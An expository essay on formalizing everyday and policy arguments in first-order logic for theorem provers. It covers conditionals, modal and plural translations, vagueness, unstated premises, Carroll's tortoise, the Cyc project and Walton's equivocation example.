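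If a first-order formula had the same meaning, its negation would rule out extra numbers, and no first-order formula can do that. To see why, take all the truths of arithmetic and the supposed negation, then add a new name c and the formulas ¬c = 0, ¬c = 1, ¬c = 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these formulas is true of the ordinary numbers, since c can name a number that the selection doesn't exclude. By the compactness theorem for first-order logic, if every finite selection is true under some interpretation, then so is the whole collection. Under that interpretation c names an extra number, which contradicts the negation.

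### "If"

Translating an everyday conditional into first-order logic can turn a modest remark into a much stronger one. A groundsman whose pitch drains well might say, "It is not true that if it rains the match is cancelled." With A for "it rains" and B for "the match is cancelled", this becomes ¬(A → B), which is equivalent to A ∧ ¬B because a material conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. A theorem prover will therefore derive that it rains, which the groundsman did not claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* points out that, by the same reasoning, nobody could deny "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" without accepting that God exists.

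A → B also follows from ¬A alone, and from B alone. This gives strange results when people are unsure of the facts, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). Someone is 90% certain that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would decline one. They would naturally put the probability that Sue will decline if she gets an offer at 10%. But the probability of the material conditional is 91%, because it is true if there is no offer (90%) and also if Sue gets an offer and declines it (1%).

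There are still good reasons to use the material conditional. Logic Matters shows that it is what general statements need. "Every number divisible by four is even" combines many conditionals, one for each number, including 3, which is neither divisible by four nor even, and 6, which is even but not divisible by four. All of them have to be true for the general statement to be true, and as material conditionals they are. The premise that the city should close every street that runs past a school can therefore be translated with material conditionals, at least if the speaker means every street. Generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", are a different case. The material conditional also explains why people need so little evidence for some conditionals. If all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, you can still conclude that if the first is not red,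 the second is.

H. P. Grice thought that "if" is the material conditional, and that its oddities come from the norms of conversation. If I know that John is in the pub and tell you that he is in the pub or the library, what I say is true but misleading, because I could have been more specific. Similarly, a person who is sure that A is false should say so rather than assert "if A, B" on that basis. *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals* (Jackson 1979) objects that people can properly assert "if the sun vanishes in ten minutes, the earth will go dark about eight minutes after that". As a material conditional, this is hardly more probable than "the sun will not vanish", so by Grice's rule they ought to assert the latter instead. Jackson keeps the material conditional's truth conditions, but adds a rule to the meaning of "if": a speaker should assert "if A, B" only when B is highly probable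 given A.

Neither theory explains the groundsman's assertion. Both explain why people don't assert certain conditionals that are supposedly true, whereas he confidently asserts something that, on the material reading, he has no reason to believe.

Robert Stalnaker's theory does better here. On this theory, "if it rains, the match is cancelled" is true if there is no match in the possible situation where it rains and everything else is as close as possible to the actual situation. Denying the sentence therefore implies nothing about the weather. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Of 100 straws, 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm, and you are about to pick one at random. "If it is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm" seems 10% likely, because only one of the ten straws over 10 cm is under 15 cm. On Stalnaker's theory it seems to be 91% likely, because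 the smallest change that makes a 10 cm straw longer than 10 cm is to make it 11 cm.

Ernest Adams set out to explain how we judge conditionals rather than when they are true. On his theory, we judge "if A, B" by supposing A and then asking how likely B is, so our confidence in the conditional should equal the probability of A ∧ B divided by the probability of A. David Lewis later proved that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always equals this ratio. In *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, Edgington (1986) argues that they do not. If so, no formula can match "if" perfectly, since every formula is true or false under each interpretation. Edgington also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, in which she favours Adams's approach but calls the subject highly controversial.

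People can check arguments without waiting for philosophers to agree. Adams counted an argument as valid if the improbability of its conclusion can never exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. If a valid argument has two premises that are each 99% certain, its conclusion is therefore at least 98% certain. Adams's theory implies that an argument that is valid with the material conditional is also valid with his conditional, provided that the conclusion contains no "if" and any conditional among the premises is a whole premise and not part of a longer one.

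The risky cases are therefore easy to spot. They are arguments with a premise that denies a conditional or contains one as a part, as the groundsman's does, and arguments whose conclusion is a conditional. Adams gave an example of the second kind: If Jones wins the election, Brown will resign immediately afterwards. If Brown dies before the election, Jones will win it. So if Brown dies before the election, Brown will resign immediately after it. This argument is valid if its conditionals are material, and both premises could be very probable.

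### Belief, possibility and obligation

A club's rules require that its treasurer be an accountant. The treasurer is Bob. It does not follow that the rules require Bob to be an accountant, since he could satisfy them by resigning. But in first-order logic, if t (the treasurer) = b (Bob), then b may replace t in any formula. If an author translates "the rules require that x be an accountant" as a predicate of x, a theorem prover will derive the unwanted conclusion in one step.

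Sentences about belief and possibility cause the same trouble. Suppose that Mill Street appears on road maps as the B1043. If Ann has never seen the number, she may believe that Mill Street runs past a school without believing that the B1043 does. Similarly, nine is necessarily greater than seven. But even if the council has nine members, it is not necessarily true that the number of councillors is greater than seven, because the council could have been smaller.

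The original Mill Street argument works even though it contains the word "should", because C(x) stands for the whole phrase "the city should close x to cars". Replacing "Mill Street" with "the B1043" is safe there, since if the city should close one, it should close the other. However, the prover has no access to the words inside a predicate, so it can't detect any conflict between C(m) and "the city may leave Mill Street open to cars" unless the author adds another axiom.

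Modal logic handles words like "necessarily" and "possibly" by adding symbols that apply to whole sentences. □A means "necessarily A", and ◇A means "possibly A". Logicians also use □A to mean "Ann believes that A" or "the rules require that A".

### Pronouns

"Anyone who owns a gun should register it" looks simpler than any of this. Let the domain include people and guns, with P(x) for "x is a person", G(y) for "y is a gun", O(x,y) for "x owns y" and S(x,y) for "x should register y". Translating the phrases in order gives:

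∀x((P(x) ∧ ∃y(G(y) ∧ O(x,y))) → S(x,y))

The last y is supposed to be the pronoun "it", but it lies outside the brackets that belong to ∃y, so nothing connects it to the gun. The formula that works is:

∀x∀y((P(x) ∧ G(y) ∧ O(x,y)) → S(x,y))

First-order logic can express this sentence, but only by turning "a gun" into "every gun". This does not always work. "Anyone who has a coin should put it in the meter" has the same grammar, but translated the same way it would mean that drivers should put in every coin they have. A student or language model translating such sentences therefore cannot rely on grammar alone.

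Walter Burley had a similar sentence in 1328, about a man who has a donkey and sees it. *Making Life Hard For First-Order Logic* (Corfield, 2020) recommends dependent type theory, a richer formal language. In it, the first half of the gun sentence can introduce a package made up of a person, a gun and the fact that the person owns the gun. The pronoun then refers to the gun in that package, and the formula keeps the structure of the English sentence. Corfield's attempt at a harder example was "Whenever someone's child speaks politely to them, they should praise them for it." Here "it" refers to the act of speaking politely, so a first-order version needs a domain that includes acts as well as people and objects.

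In the comments, Richard Williamson objected that finding a good formula for each tricky sentence is not the same as having a systematic method for producing the formulas. Corfield thought such a method was nearly impossible to demand, because nobody could provide one even for the restricted language of mathematics textbooks. Williamson's point applies at least as strongly to first-order logic, so an author has to use judgment in translating an argument before any machine can work on it.

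### Vague words

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. Taking away one grain never turns a heap into something that is not a heap. So one grain of sand makes a heap. With H(n) for "n grains make a heap", this paradox is easy to formalize:

- H(10,000)
- ∀n(H(n + 1) → H(n))
- Therefore H(1)

A prover can derive the conclusion by using modus ponens 9,999 times. The argument is valid, so at least one premise must be false, and the general one is the obvious candidate. But in first-order logic, denying it means asserting ∃n(H(n + 1) ∧ ¬H(n)). Few people believe this, because it says that a single grain makes the difference at some exact number of grains. If one more metre never makes a difference, the same reasoning would show that a street ten miles away is near the school.

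Wehr calls his many-interpretations view of vague words "vagueness as plurality of intended models". Every acceptable interpretation of "heap" has an exact boundary, but the boundaries differ. The general premise is false under all of these interpretations, so Wehr's readers should reject it strongly. "There is an exact boundary" is true under all of them, while "the boundary is at 412 grains" is true under only some of them, if any. The solution is tidy, but it requires people to accept that there is a boundary while denying that any particular number is definitely the boundary. It also moves some of the vagueness to the set of acceptable interpretations, which nobody can list exactly. Wehr acknowledges this when he writes that readers have a "vague set" of them in mind.

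This is probably good enough for most arguments about policy, where borderline cases can stay open. But sometimes the answer to a question depends on how an author makes its words precise. Wehr's example is Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already filled them. He says it is not hard to find two reasonable formalizations with opposite answers, and that many commentators have overlooked this.

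### Putting more into the domain

Defenders of first-order logic can grant everything so far and still have a strong reply. The proofs about "most" and the critics concern formulas that are limited to the original vocabulary and the original things. Nothing prevents an author from adding more of both. W. V. Quine handled the critics by adding sets:

∃s(∃u u ∈ s ∧ ∀u(u ∈ s → Critic(u)) ∧ ∀u∀v((u ∈ s ∧ Admires(u,v)) → (v ∈ s ∧ ¬u = v)))

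There is a set s with at least one member, all its members are critics, and each member admires only other members. The quantifiers are first-order, and s is an object in the domain.

"Most" yields to the same approach. In any finite group, most people are in favour if it is possible to pair each opponent with a different supporter and still have a supporter left over. So let p range over pairings, let x, y and z range over residents, and let M(p,x,y) be "p pairs x with y":

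∃p(∀x(¬F(x) → ∃y(F(y) ∧ M(p,x,y))) ∧ ∀x∀y∀z((M(p,x,z) ∧ M(p,y,z)) → x = y) ∧ ∃z(F(z) ∧ ∀x ¬M(p,x,z)))

The author also has to supply axioms about which pairings exist, because otherwise the domain would lack the relevant pairing under some interpretations. Alternatively, the author can put numbers in the domain and compare two totals, the way Wehr works with hair counts in the Leighton Hay argument.

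For the modal words, the extra things are possible worlds, or complete ways that things might be. Logicians already use worlds to explain what □ and ◇ mean, and Wehr turns the standard explanation into a translation:

- Every predicate gets an extra place for a world, so that Accountant(w,x) means "x is an accountant in w". Names and function symbols get one too, so that t(w) is whoever is treasurer in w.
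- "And", "or", "not" and the material conditional stay as they are.
- "Necessarily A", said of a world w, becomes ∀v(R(w,v) → A(v)), where R(w,v) means that v is reachable from w, and A(v) is the translation of A for the world v.
- "Possibly A" becomes ∃v(R(w,v) ∧ A(v)).

The reachable worlds depend on the expression. For "necessarily", they might be all worlds possible in the relevant sense; for "Ann believes that", the worlds that fit everything she believes; and for "the rules require that", the worlds in which everybody obeys the rules.

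Let a be the actual world. The club's rule becomes ∀v(R(a,v) → Accountant(v,t(v))), and "the treasurer is Bob" becomes t(a) = b(a). The prover can no longer derive ∀v(R(a,v) → Accountant(v,b(v))), because the treasurer may be someone other than Bob in a world where everyone obeys the rules. This blocks the invalid inference without changing the ordinary rule for identity.

Quantifying over worlds can also give a better translation of the groundsman's denial. If "if it rains, the match is cancelled" means ∀v(R(a,v) → (Rain(v) → Cancelled(v))), then his denial is ∃v(R(a,v) ∧ Rain(v) ∧ ¬Cancelled(v)). This only requires some reachable world in which it rains and the match goes ahead. The translation still uses the material conditional, but inside a general statement, so denying that statement doesn't commit him to saying that it will actually rain.

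Wehr cites a 1996 book by Maria Manzano, who showed that first-order logic with sorts can simulate modal logic, several related logics and even logics that quantify over properties. He adds that a reviewer said she overstated how useful such translations are. His own claim is narrower, because someone writing a single proof needs to simulate only the features that the proof uses. He conjectures that a richer logic is hard to translate only to the extent that its formulas were already hard to interpret. If that is right, an author loses little by avoiding the richer logic.

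### Fitch's paradox

Wehr tests this policy on a well-known puzzle in modal logic, Fitch's paradox of knowability. Some philosophers believe that every truth is knowable, in the sense that somebody could know it. Write K for "somebody knows that". The paradox runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is a truth that nobody knows, so that P ∧ ¬KP is true.
2. If every truth is knowable, then somebody could know this one: ◇K(P ∧ ¬KP).
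3. Anybody who knew it would know P and would also know that nobody knows P. But whatever people know is true, so nobody would know P, which is a contradiction.
4. So nobody could know P ∧ ¬KP, and the supposition was false. Somebody already knows every truth.

A mild claim about what people could know seems to have led to an absurd one about what they do know. Wehr translates the argument into first-order logic with worlds and two relations of reachability, R for "possibly" and E for knowledge. "Somebody in w knows P" becomes ∀v(E(w,v) → P(v)). Let U(w) abbreviate the translation of "P is true in w and nobody in w knows it". The knowability premise, applied to this unknown truth, is then:

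∀w(U(w) → ∃v(R(w,v) ∧ ∀u(E(v,u) → U(u))))

The only other premise a critic could challenge is that whatever people know is true, as applied to "nobody knows P". The rest follows from these two premises or from logic alone.

Suppose first that E connects every world to every other. Then somebody knows P only if P is true in every world. The premise about knowledge becomes trivially true. The second half of the knowability premise would require P to be true in every world and false in some world, which is impossible. So the knowability premise can be true only if U is false in every world, which is the paradox's conclusion. Wehr says the argument is circular on this reading.

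If E does not connect every world to every other, the formulas do not simplify, and Wehr thinks nobody can judge them until the author explains what the worlds and the two relations are. The English gloss "whatever people know is true" seems obvious for ordinary facts, but it becomes misleading for "nobody knows P", because the worlds that sentence concerns depend on which ones are reachable from the world where it is evaluated. Wehr notes that Jonathan Kvanvig has made a similar criticism. In Wehr's format, a critic would not have to work this out and could instead make a semantic criticism of R, E or the worlds and wait for an answer. Wehr even claims that the lack of such explanations is the only reason philosophers have not resolved the paradoxes of modal logic.

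That last claim is hard to accept. The charge of circularity applies only to a peculiar case in which people can know nothing that might have been false, and few believers in knowability have that in mind. As for the complaint about unclear symbols, the paradox can also be stated in English, where it depends on the principles that whatever people know is true and that anyone who knows two things together knows each of them. A person who accepts both has a problem to solve, even if nobody can explain what the worlds are. Wehr introduced the worlds himself, through the translation, and then objected that their meaning was obscure. Still, his approach gives a critic a definite question to ask about each premise, which the English version does not.

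### What the coding costs

The author's guide needs an entry for each new symbol, and some of those entries are harder to write than the argument was. To explain which worlds are reachable for "the city should", an author has to describe the worlds in which the city does what it ought to do, and the dispute about Mill Street is over what it ought to do. The translation of belief has the unwelcome consequence that Ann believes everything that follows from her beliefs, including theorems she has never heard of. This is because if A implies B, and A is true in every world that fits her beliefs, then B is true in all those worlds too. An author can avoid this with a more elaborate theory of belief, but that requires more symbols.

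The groundsman's formula also has a problem, because it treats a conditional as a statement about all reachable worlds. "If you toss this coin ten times, you will get at least one head" is almost certain, but on this reading it is false if any reachable world has ten tails in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against a close variant of Stalnaker's theory. An author could respond by putting probabilities into the axioms, as Wehr recommends, but would then be taking a side in the debate between Adams, Stalnaker and the others, even though the groundsman only wanted to say that his pitch drains well.

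George Boolos disliked Quine's use of sets for a related reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) explains. Boolos thought it was mere prejudice to insist on paraphrasing plurals away, since everybody understands "there are some things". He proposed a plural quantifier with its own variables, so the sentence about the critics would begin "there are some critics such that…" and not mention a set. His logic is closer to what the speaker said, but it goes beyond the first-order logic that Wehr's provers use.

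Wehr's general answer is that the complexity was already there and the formula only exposes it. That is fair for "if", "ought" and "might have", because people disagree about what these words mean, and an argument can depend on that disagreement without anyone noticing. But with "most", the complexity comes from the logic. Nobody is confused by the statement that most residents are in favour, and the definition in terms of pairings is much harder to understand than the sentence it replaces.

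This affects who can check the result. After a short lesson in the symbols, the letter-writer could probably confirm that ∀x(S(x) → C(x)) is what she meant. She is unlikely to recognize her claim about the residents in a formula about pairings, so she will have to rely on the author's English version, as Wehr feared readers would.

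## Unstated premises and shifting meanings

The resident who wrote about Mill Street stated her general premise, but people more often say only "Mill Street runs past a school, so the city should close it to cars." In symbols, the premise is S(m) and the conclusion is C(m). The argument is invalid because S(m) is true and C(m) is false under some interpretations. Traditional logic calls an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and almost every everyday argument is one.

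The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two newspaper arguments that each leave a premise unstated. The first is that small businesses are important because they give entrepreneurs opportunities and create more satisfying jobs than large traditional companies do. The missing premise is roughly that anything with these effects is important, which hardly anyone would dispute. In the second, a writer calls conservative opposition to embryo research shortsighted and stubborn, on the grounds that abortions happen anyway and that scientists could save lives with embryos that now end up in the garbage. Here people disagree about the unstated premise, that it is right to use whatever other people are going to throw away. An opponent could accept both stated premises and still reject it.

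### A premise that always works

Anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For Mill Street this is S(m) → C(m), and the conclusion follows by modus ponens. But the same method works for "Mill Street has ten letters in its name, so the city should close it to cars".

The added premise, which logicians call the associated conditional, gives a doubter no reason to change their mind. If the first part of a material conditional is true, the whole conditional is true exactly when its second part is. So a neighbour who knows that Mill Street runs past a school, and is 30% confident that the city should close the street, should also be 30% confident in the added premise, S(m) → C(m). The author has to find a better premise to learn anything from formalizing the argument.

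### Choosing a better premise

One rule is to add the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, which seems fair because the speaker then has to defend no more than the argument needs. Unfortunately, this premise is always the associated conditional, S(m) → C(m). Let Q be any premise that makes the argument valid when added to S(m), and consider an interpretation under which Q is true. If S(m) is also true, then C(m) is true, and so is the conditional. If S(m) is false, the conditional is true. Q therefore entails the conditional.

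Insisting on a general premise does not help, because a premise can have the form of a generalization and still cover only one case. The formula ∀x((S(x) ∧ x = m) → C(x)) applies to every street that runs past a school and is Mill Street, so it is equivalent to S(m) → C(m). Less obvious versions are common. A speaker who dislikes the implications of a general premise can keep adding conditions until it covers only the case in question.

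Another approach is to use the premise the speaker had in mind. This is the right aim for a historian, or for a critic who wants to avoid misrepresenting an opponent. But people often have no definite premise in mind, and asking them may only lead them to invent one. If 300 residents sign a petition, each may be assuming something different. The intended premise may also be too weak to make the argument valid, as with the reasonable view that "the city should usually close streets that run past schools."

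A charitable reader chooses the premise that makes the argument as good as possible. This helps when the goal is to decide whether the city should close Mill Street, because the best version of an argument is the one worth answering. However, readers disagree about which premises are plausible, so a cyclist and a delivery driver would repair the argument differently. A charitable reader can also miss mistakes. When the neighbour said that the only streets the city should close are ones that run past a school, a charitable reader might have reversed the conditional to make the argument valid, even though the neighbour may have meant exactly what he said. In the embryo example, a charitable reader might add that researchers need the woman's consent, which the writer never mentioned.

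Since none of these rules is reliable, it is usually better to propose a general premise and ask the speaker about another case. For example, the premise might be that every street that runs past a school should be closed. Would the resident then close the High Street, which has a school on it and carries all the buses? If not, she can say what makes Mill Street different, and her answer should be added to the premise.

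Wehr's format avoids much of the guesswork because authors formalize their own arguments and state their own premises. But an author could still label the associated conditional an assumption. A theorem prover would accept the result, so a reader would have to be the one to reject the assumption.

### Carroll's tortoise

If an argument is already valid, the associated conditional is useless for a different reason. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, made the point in a short dialogue of 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles presents the Tortoise with an argument from geometry:

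- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this as a further premise, C. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, pointing out that he has yet to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D, and then needs another premise for the same reason. Months later Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise expects millions more steps.

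Achilles goes wrong by agreeing to write C down as a premise. Since A and B already entail Z, C is true under every interpretation, and adding it does not change what follows from the premises. The Tortoise accepts A and B, which are all the premises he needs, but refuses to draw the conclusion, and accepting another premise cannot make him draw it.

In a theorem prover, modus ponens is an instruction, not a premise. If a programmer deleted it and added a sentence describing modus ponens to the list of premises, the program would have one more premise and no way to use it. Logicians can choose how much of a system to put into axioms and how much into rules. Some systems have many axioms and hardly any rules except modus ponens, while others have only rules. But a system with axioms and no rules could not prove anything except the axioms themselves.

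A simple test for an unstated premise is whether the conditional from the stated premises to the conclusion is a logical truth. In Carroll's argument, "if A and B, then Z" is a logical truth, so the argument is complete. In the short argument about Mill Street, S(m) → C(m) is false under some interpretations, so the argument is missing a premise.

Whether an inference passes the test depends on what counts as logic. First-order logic has rules only for its own symbols, such as "for all" and "not", so the earlier inference from foxes to vixens also fails. The author has to add the premise that all vixens are foxes, along with one for every other connection between ordinary words that the argument relies on.

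### Cyc

Many of these premises are things nobody ever says. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He notes that saying such things to another person would probably confuse or insult them.

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write this knowledge down in logic. The original plan, according to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), was to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would need to know to understand them. The work continued for decades. According to *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (Cycorp, 2021), a brochure from its developer, Cyc has about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions, and cost a quarter of a billion dollars. *Getting from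 Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the labour at 2,000 person-years.

To find out which facts to write down, Cycorp's staff looked for places where a text relies on the reader's knowledge, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". Cyc therefore needs the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, for instance by replacing "horses have heads" with "animals have heads". Generalizing could save a lot of work. Separate rules stating that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would number on the order of a hundred million. The staff instead entered the biological classification of species,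 plus one rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Lenat and Marcus show how many premises a small inference can need. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Almost everyone would say yes, but to derive this answer in first-order logic they add six premises:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
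- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- If you see something happen, you know who is doing it and what they are doing.
- People are happy when they learn of a significant accomplishment by someone they love.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Even this list seems to be missing a premise. By the fourth premise, the parent knows that the daughter is walking, but not that she has never walked before. A father who assumes that she already walks at nursery would see her first step without finding out that it is an accomplishment. If it is enough that he finds out about an event that is in fact an accomplishment, the fifth premise becomes less plausible, since an accomplishment he does not recognize may not make him happy.

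First-order logic was too limited for Cyc, whose designers wanted to represent almost anything people say to each other, such as a claim about what one government wants another to worry about. By the late 1980s they were using CycL, a language that includes all of first-order logic but also allows statements about other statements. Wehr would handle reports of beliefs by adding possible worlds to the domain, which is manageable for someone writing a single argument. But the Cyc team needed one language for every subject and could not design a new coding each time.

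Cyc's developers also gave up on making the whole collection of assertions consistent. Most of the rules have exceptions, so the system collects arguments for and against an answer and then compares them. Each assertion also belongs to a context, and only assertions within the same context have to be consistent. "There are Jedi" is true in the *Star Wars* context and false in the real-world one. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

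Reasoning in such an expressive language was slow. Cyc answers questions with more than 1,100 special-purpose programs, including one for quadratic equations and another for chains of relations such as "is located in". It also had a general theorem prover, which it used only when everything else failed. Lenat reports that more than a million consecutive queries to the prover ran out of time. Around 2013 his team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Wehr had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. In his long argument about assisted suicide, he sometimes had to specify which axioms the prover should use, because there were too many for it to find the relevant ones.

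Cyc found paying users, and Cycorp reports hundreds of deployments for companies and government agencies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system would explain why it had selected each patient. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that could link a genetic mutation to a disease. These chains often led to predictions, for example about a patient's vitamin D levels, which researchers could check against their records.

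Outside the company, opinions are mostly unfavourable. Davis, who also works on common-sense reasoning, reports that AI researchers on the whole regard Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that very few of them have used it, but he adds that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, concludes that the system still shows no evidence of general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on research partly because it was closed to outsiders. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder and calls it a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

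Davis also explains why the dispute is hard to settle. People wrote the assertions by hand, so nearly all of them are presumably true. The important question is how much of common sense they cover, and nobody has a list of it to compare them with. As of 2016, the company had published very few examples of what the system could infer, most of them simple.

Even a complete Cyc could supply only some of the unstated premises in an argument about policy. It could supply the premise that cars sometimes injure children, which nobody on Mill Street would dispute, but not the premise that the city should close every street that runs past a school, because that is one side's opinion and not common sense. OpenCyc, the public version that the ReasonBase proposal relied on for its axioms, would help even less, because most of its about two million facts only classify things.

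Davis also suspects that Cyc's developers may have used the same symbol in slightly different senses over the years, which would be hard to detect. Two assertions containing the symbol could then each be true in a different sense, with no single sense that makes both true. An argument with only a few premises can have the same defect.

### Why nobody should marry

Douglas Walton, an informal logician, constructed a deliberately bad argument to illustrate this kind of equivocation. Slightly reworded, it runs:

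- Marrying someone involves promising to live with them for the rest of your life.
- Nobody can safely predict that they will be compatible with another person for life.
- You should not promise something unless you can safely predict that you will keep the promise.
- Two people who are not compatible cannot live together.
- You should not promise to do something that you cannot do.
- So nobody should ever marry.

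Wehr formalizes the argument as a toy example and drops the fifth line as redundant. His version keeps track of dates, but the structure is easier to see without them. Take any two people, p and q. Let T be the proposition that they will live together until one of them dies, and K the proposition that they will be compatible until then. The stated premises become:

- Does(p, marry q) → Does(p, promise T)
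- ¬CanPredict(x, K), for every person x
- ¬CanPredict(p, A) → ShouldNot(p, promise A), for every proposition A
- ¬Holds(K) → ¬Holds(T)

These premises do not entail that p should not marry q. Nothing in them connects predicting T with predicting K, or a forbidden promise with a forbidden marriage. Wehr therefore adds two unstated premises and labels them assertions, a label he uses for axioms that he intends to be uncontroversial:

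- If p can safely predict A, and A implies B, then p can safely predict B: (CanPredict(p, A) ∧ (Holds(A) → Holds(B))) → CanPredict(p, B)
- If p should not do a, and doing b requires doing a, then p should not do b: (ShouldNot(p, a) ∧ (Does(p, b) → Does(p, a))) → ShouldNot(p, b)

Now the conclusion follows:

1. If T holds, then K holds, because incompatible people cannot live together.
2. Nobody can safely predict K.
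3. So p cannot safely predict T. Otherwise, by line 1 and the assertion about predicting, p could safely predict K.
4. So p should not promise T.
5. Marrying q involves promising T, so by the assertion about forbidden acts, p should not marry q.

Since p and q could be anyone, nobody should marry. The proof is valid, and a theorem prover has no reason to reject it.

The trouble is that "compatible" can have a weaker or stronger sense. In a very weak sense, two people are compatible unless one is a physical danger to the other or takes legal action to remove them from the home. It is then plausible that incompatible people cannot live together, but the premise about prediction is false, because many people can safely predict that they will be compatible with their partner for life in this sense. In a stronger sense, compatible people have to get along reasonably well. This is much harder to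 predict for a whole lifetime, but the premise about living together is false, because plenty of couples who do not get along still share a home.

In the formal version, "compatible" is one symbol with one extension under any given interpretation, so equivocation cannot occur inside the proof. A reader equivocates by accepting the second premise in the strong sense of the word and the fourth in the weak sense.

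Using two symbols can expose the mistake. Let K₁ mean that the couple will be compatible in the strong sense, and K₂ that they will be compatible in the weak sense. If the second premise is about K₁ and the fourth is about K₂, both are plausible, but the argument is no longer valid. To repair it, the author would have to add that K₂ implies K₁, which means that any two people who stay out of the courts and do each other no harm will get along. An equivocation can therefore act like an unstated premise that nobody would accept if it were written down.

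### Criticizing the argument

Wehr's rules do not require the critic to guess which sense the author meant. The critic begins with semantic criticisms, because the guide defines neither "can safely predict" nor "compatible". Wehr suggests that a person can safely predict something only if they consider it at least 80% likely, or 90% in a second version. If the threshold were much closer to 100%, the claim that people should promise only what they can safely predict would be easy to dispute.

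Once the author explains what "compatible" means, the critic can reject at least one premise. If the sense is very weak, the critic rejects the premise about prediction. If it is at least moderately strong, the critic rejects the premise about living together. If it is in between, the critic can reject both.

An author who sees this coming may refuse to explain. Wehr's solution is for the critic to introduce two predicates with clear meanings, one for couples who get along and one for couples who would try to kill each other if they met. The critic then defines two possibilities:

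- "Compatible" is very weak if all couples who are not murderous are compatible.
- "Compatible" is moderately strong if all compatible couples get along.

The critic adds axioms stating that the word cannot have both meanings at once, and that in each remaining case at least one of the two premises is false. These axioms cover every meaning the author could choose, so staying vague does not help the author.

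The procedure is slower than asking, in English, "What do you mean by compatible?" Wehr also invented the stubborn author, so the example does not show how a real dispute would go. But the procedure keeps the objection on record in a form that later readers can check, and the author cannot answer it by changing the subject.

A literal-minded critic can also object to the premise about living together. Wehr's full version applies to periods of any length, but even two thoroughly incompatible people can live together for a few days. Under Wehr's rules, the critic should raise this objection, and the author can respond by limiting the premise to periods of at least a year.

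### The two assertions

Wehr directs his criticism at the stated premises and leaves the two assertions alone. They have a problem of their own, which his discussion of the argument does not mention. In English they contain the words "implies" and "requires", but in the formulas these words become material conditionals, which are true whenever their first part is false. The assertion about forbidden acts therefore has a strange consequence, which takes two lines to derive:

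1. Suppose that Ann should not do a, and that she does not do b. Then Does(Ann, b) is false, so Does(Ann, b) → Does(Ann, a) is true.
2. By the assertion, Ann should not do b.

So if there is anything Ann should not do, then she also should not do any act that she does not do. If she should not steal a bicycle today, and she does not give blood today, then she should not give blood today. The result is worse if she does steal the bicycle, because Does(Ann, a) is then true. That makes the conditional true for every act b, so every act is forbidden to her, including returning the bicycle.

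Much of the conclusion about marriage also follows without any of Walton's reasoning about promises and compatibility. For everyone who stays single, "they should not marry" follows from this assertion and the fact that there is something else they should not do.

The assertion about predicting has a similar flaw, because a material conditional is also true whenever its second part is true. The assertion therefore implies that if Ann can safely predict one proposition, she can safely predict every true one. Wehr intends the propositions to be only about couples living together, or being compatible, until one of them dies, but this reduces the problem only slightly. Suppose that "compatible" has its weak sense and Ann can safely predict that she and Bob will be compatible for life. Then, for every couple in Peru who will in fact live together until one of them dies, she can also safely predict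 that they will do so.

A theorem prover accepts all this, since it only determines what follows from the axioms. Checking that the axioms are consistent would not help either, because they are all true under an interpretation in which nobody marries, nobody can safely predict anything, all couples are compatible and every act is forbidden.

The right response is to apply Wehr's own rule that an author who means more by "if" than the material conditional should express the extra meaning in further axioms. "Requires" clearly means more than the material conditional. A reader could make a translation criticism, because the English version of each assertion is much more plausible than its formula. But that reader would have to study the formula, and these are the axioms readers are least likely to study, because the author has labelled them uncontroversial.

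One repair is to read "doing b requires doing a" as meaning that in every reachable possible world where Ann does b, she also does a. Her not giving blood today then doesn't prove that giving blood requires stealing a bicycle, because in some reachable worlds she gives blood and steals no bicycle. The first premise has to change as well, so that marrying involves the promise in every reachable world, not just the actual one. The guide would then have to explain which worlds are reachable.

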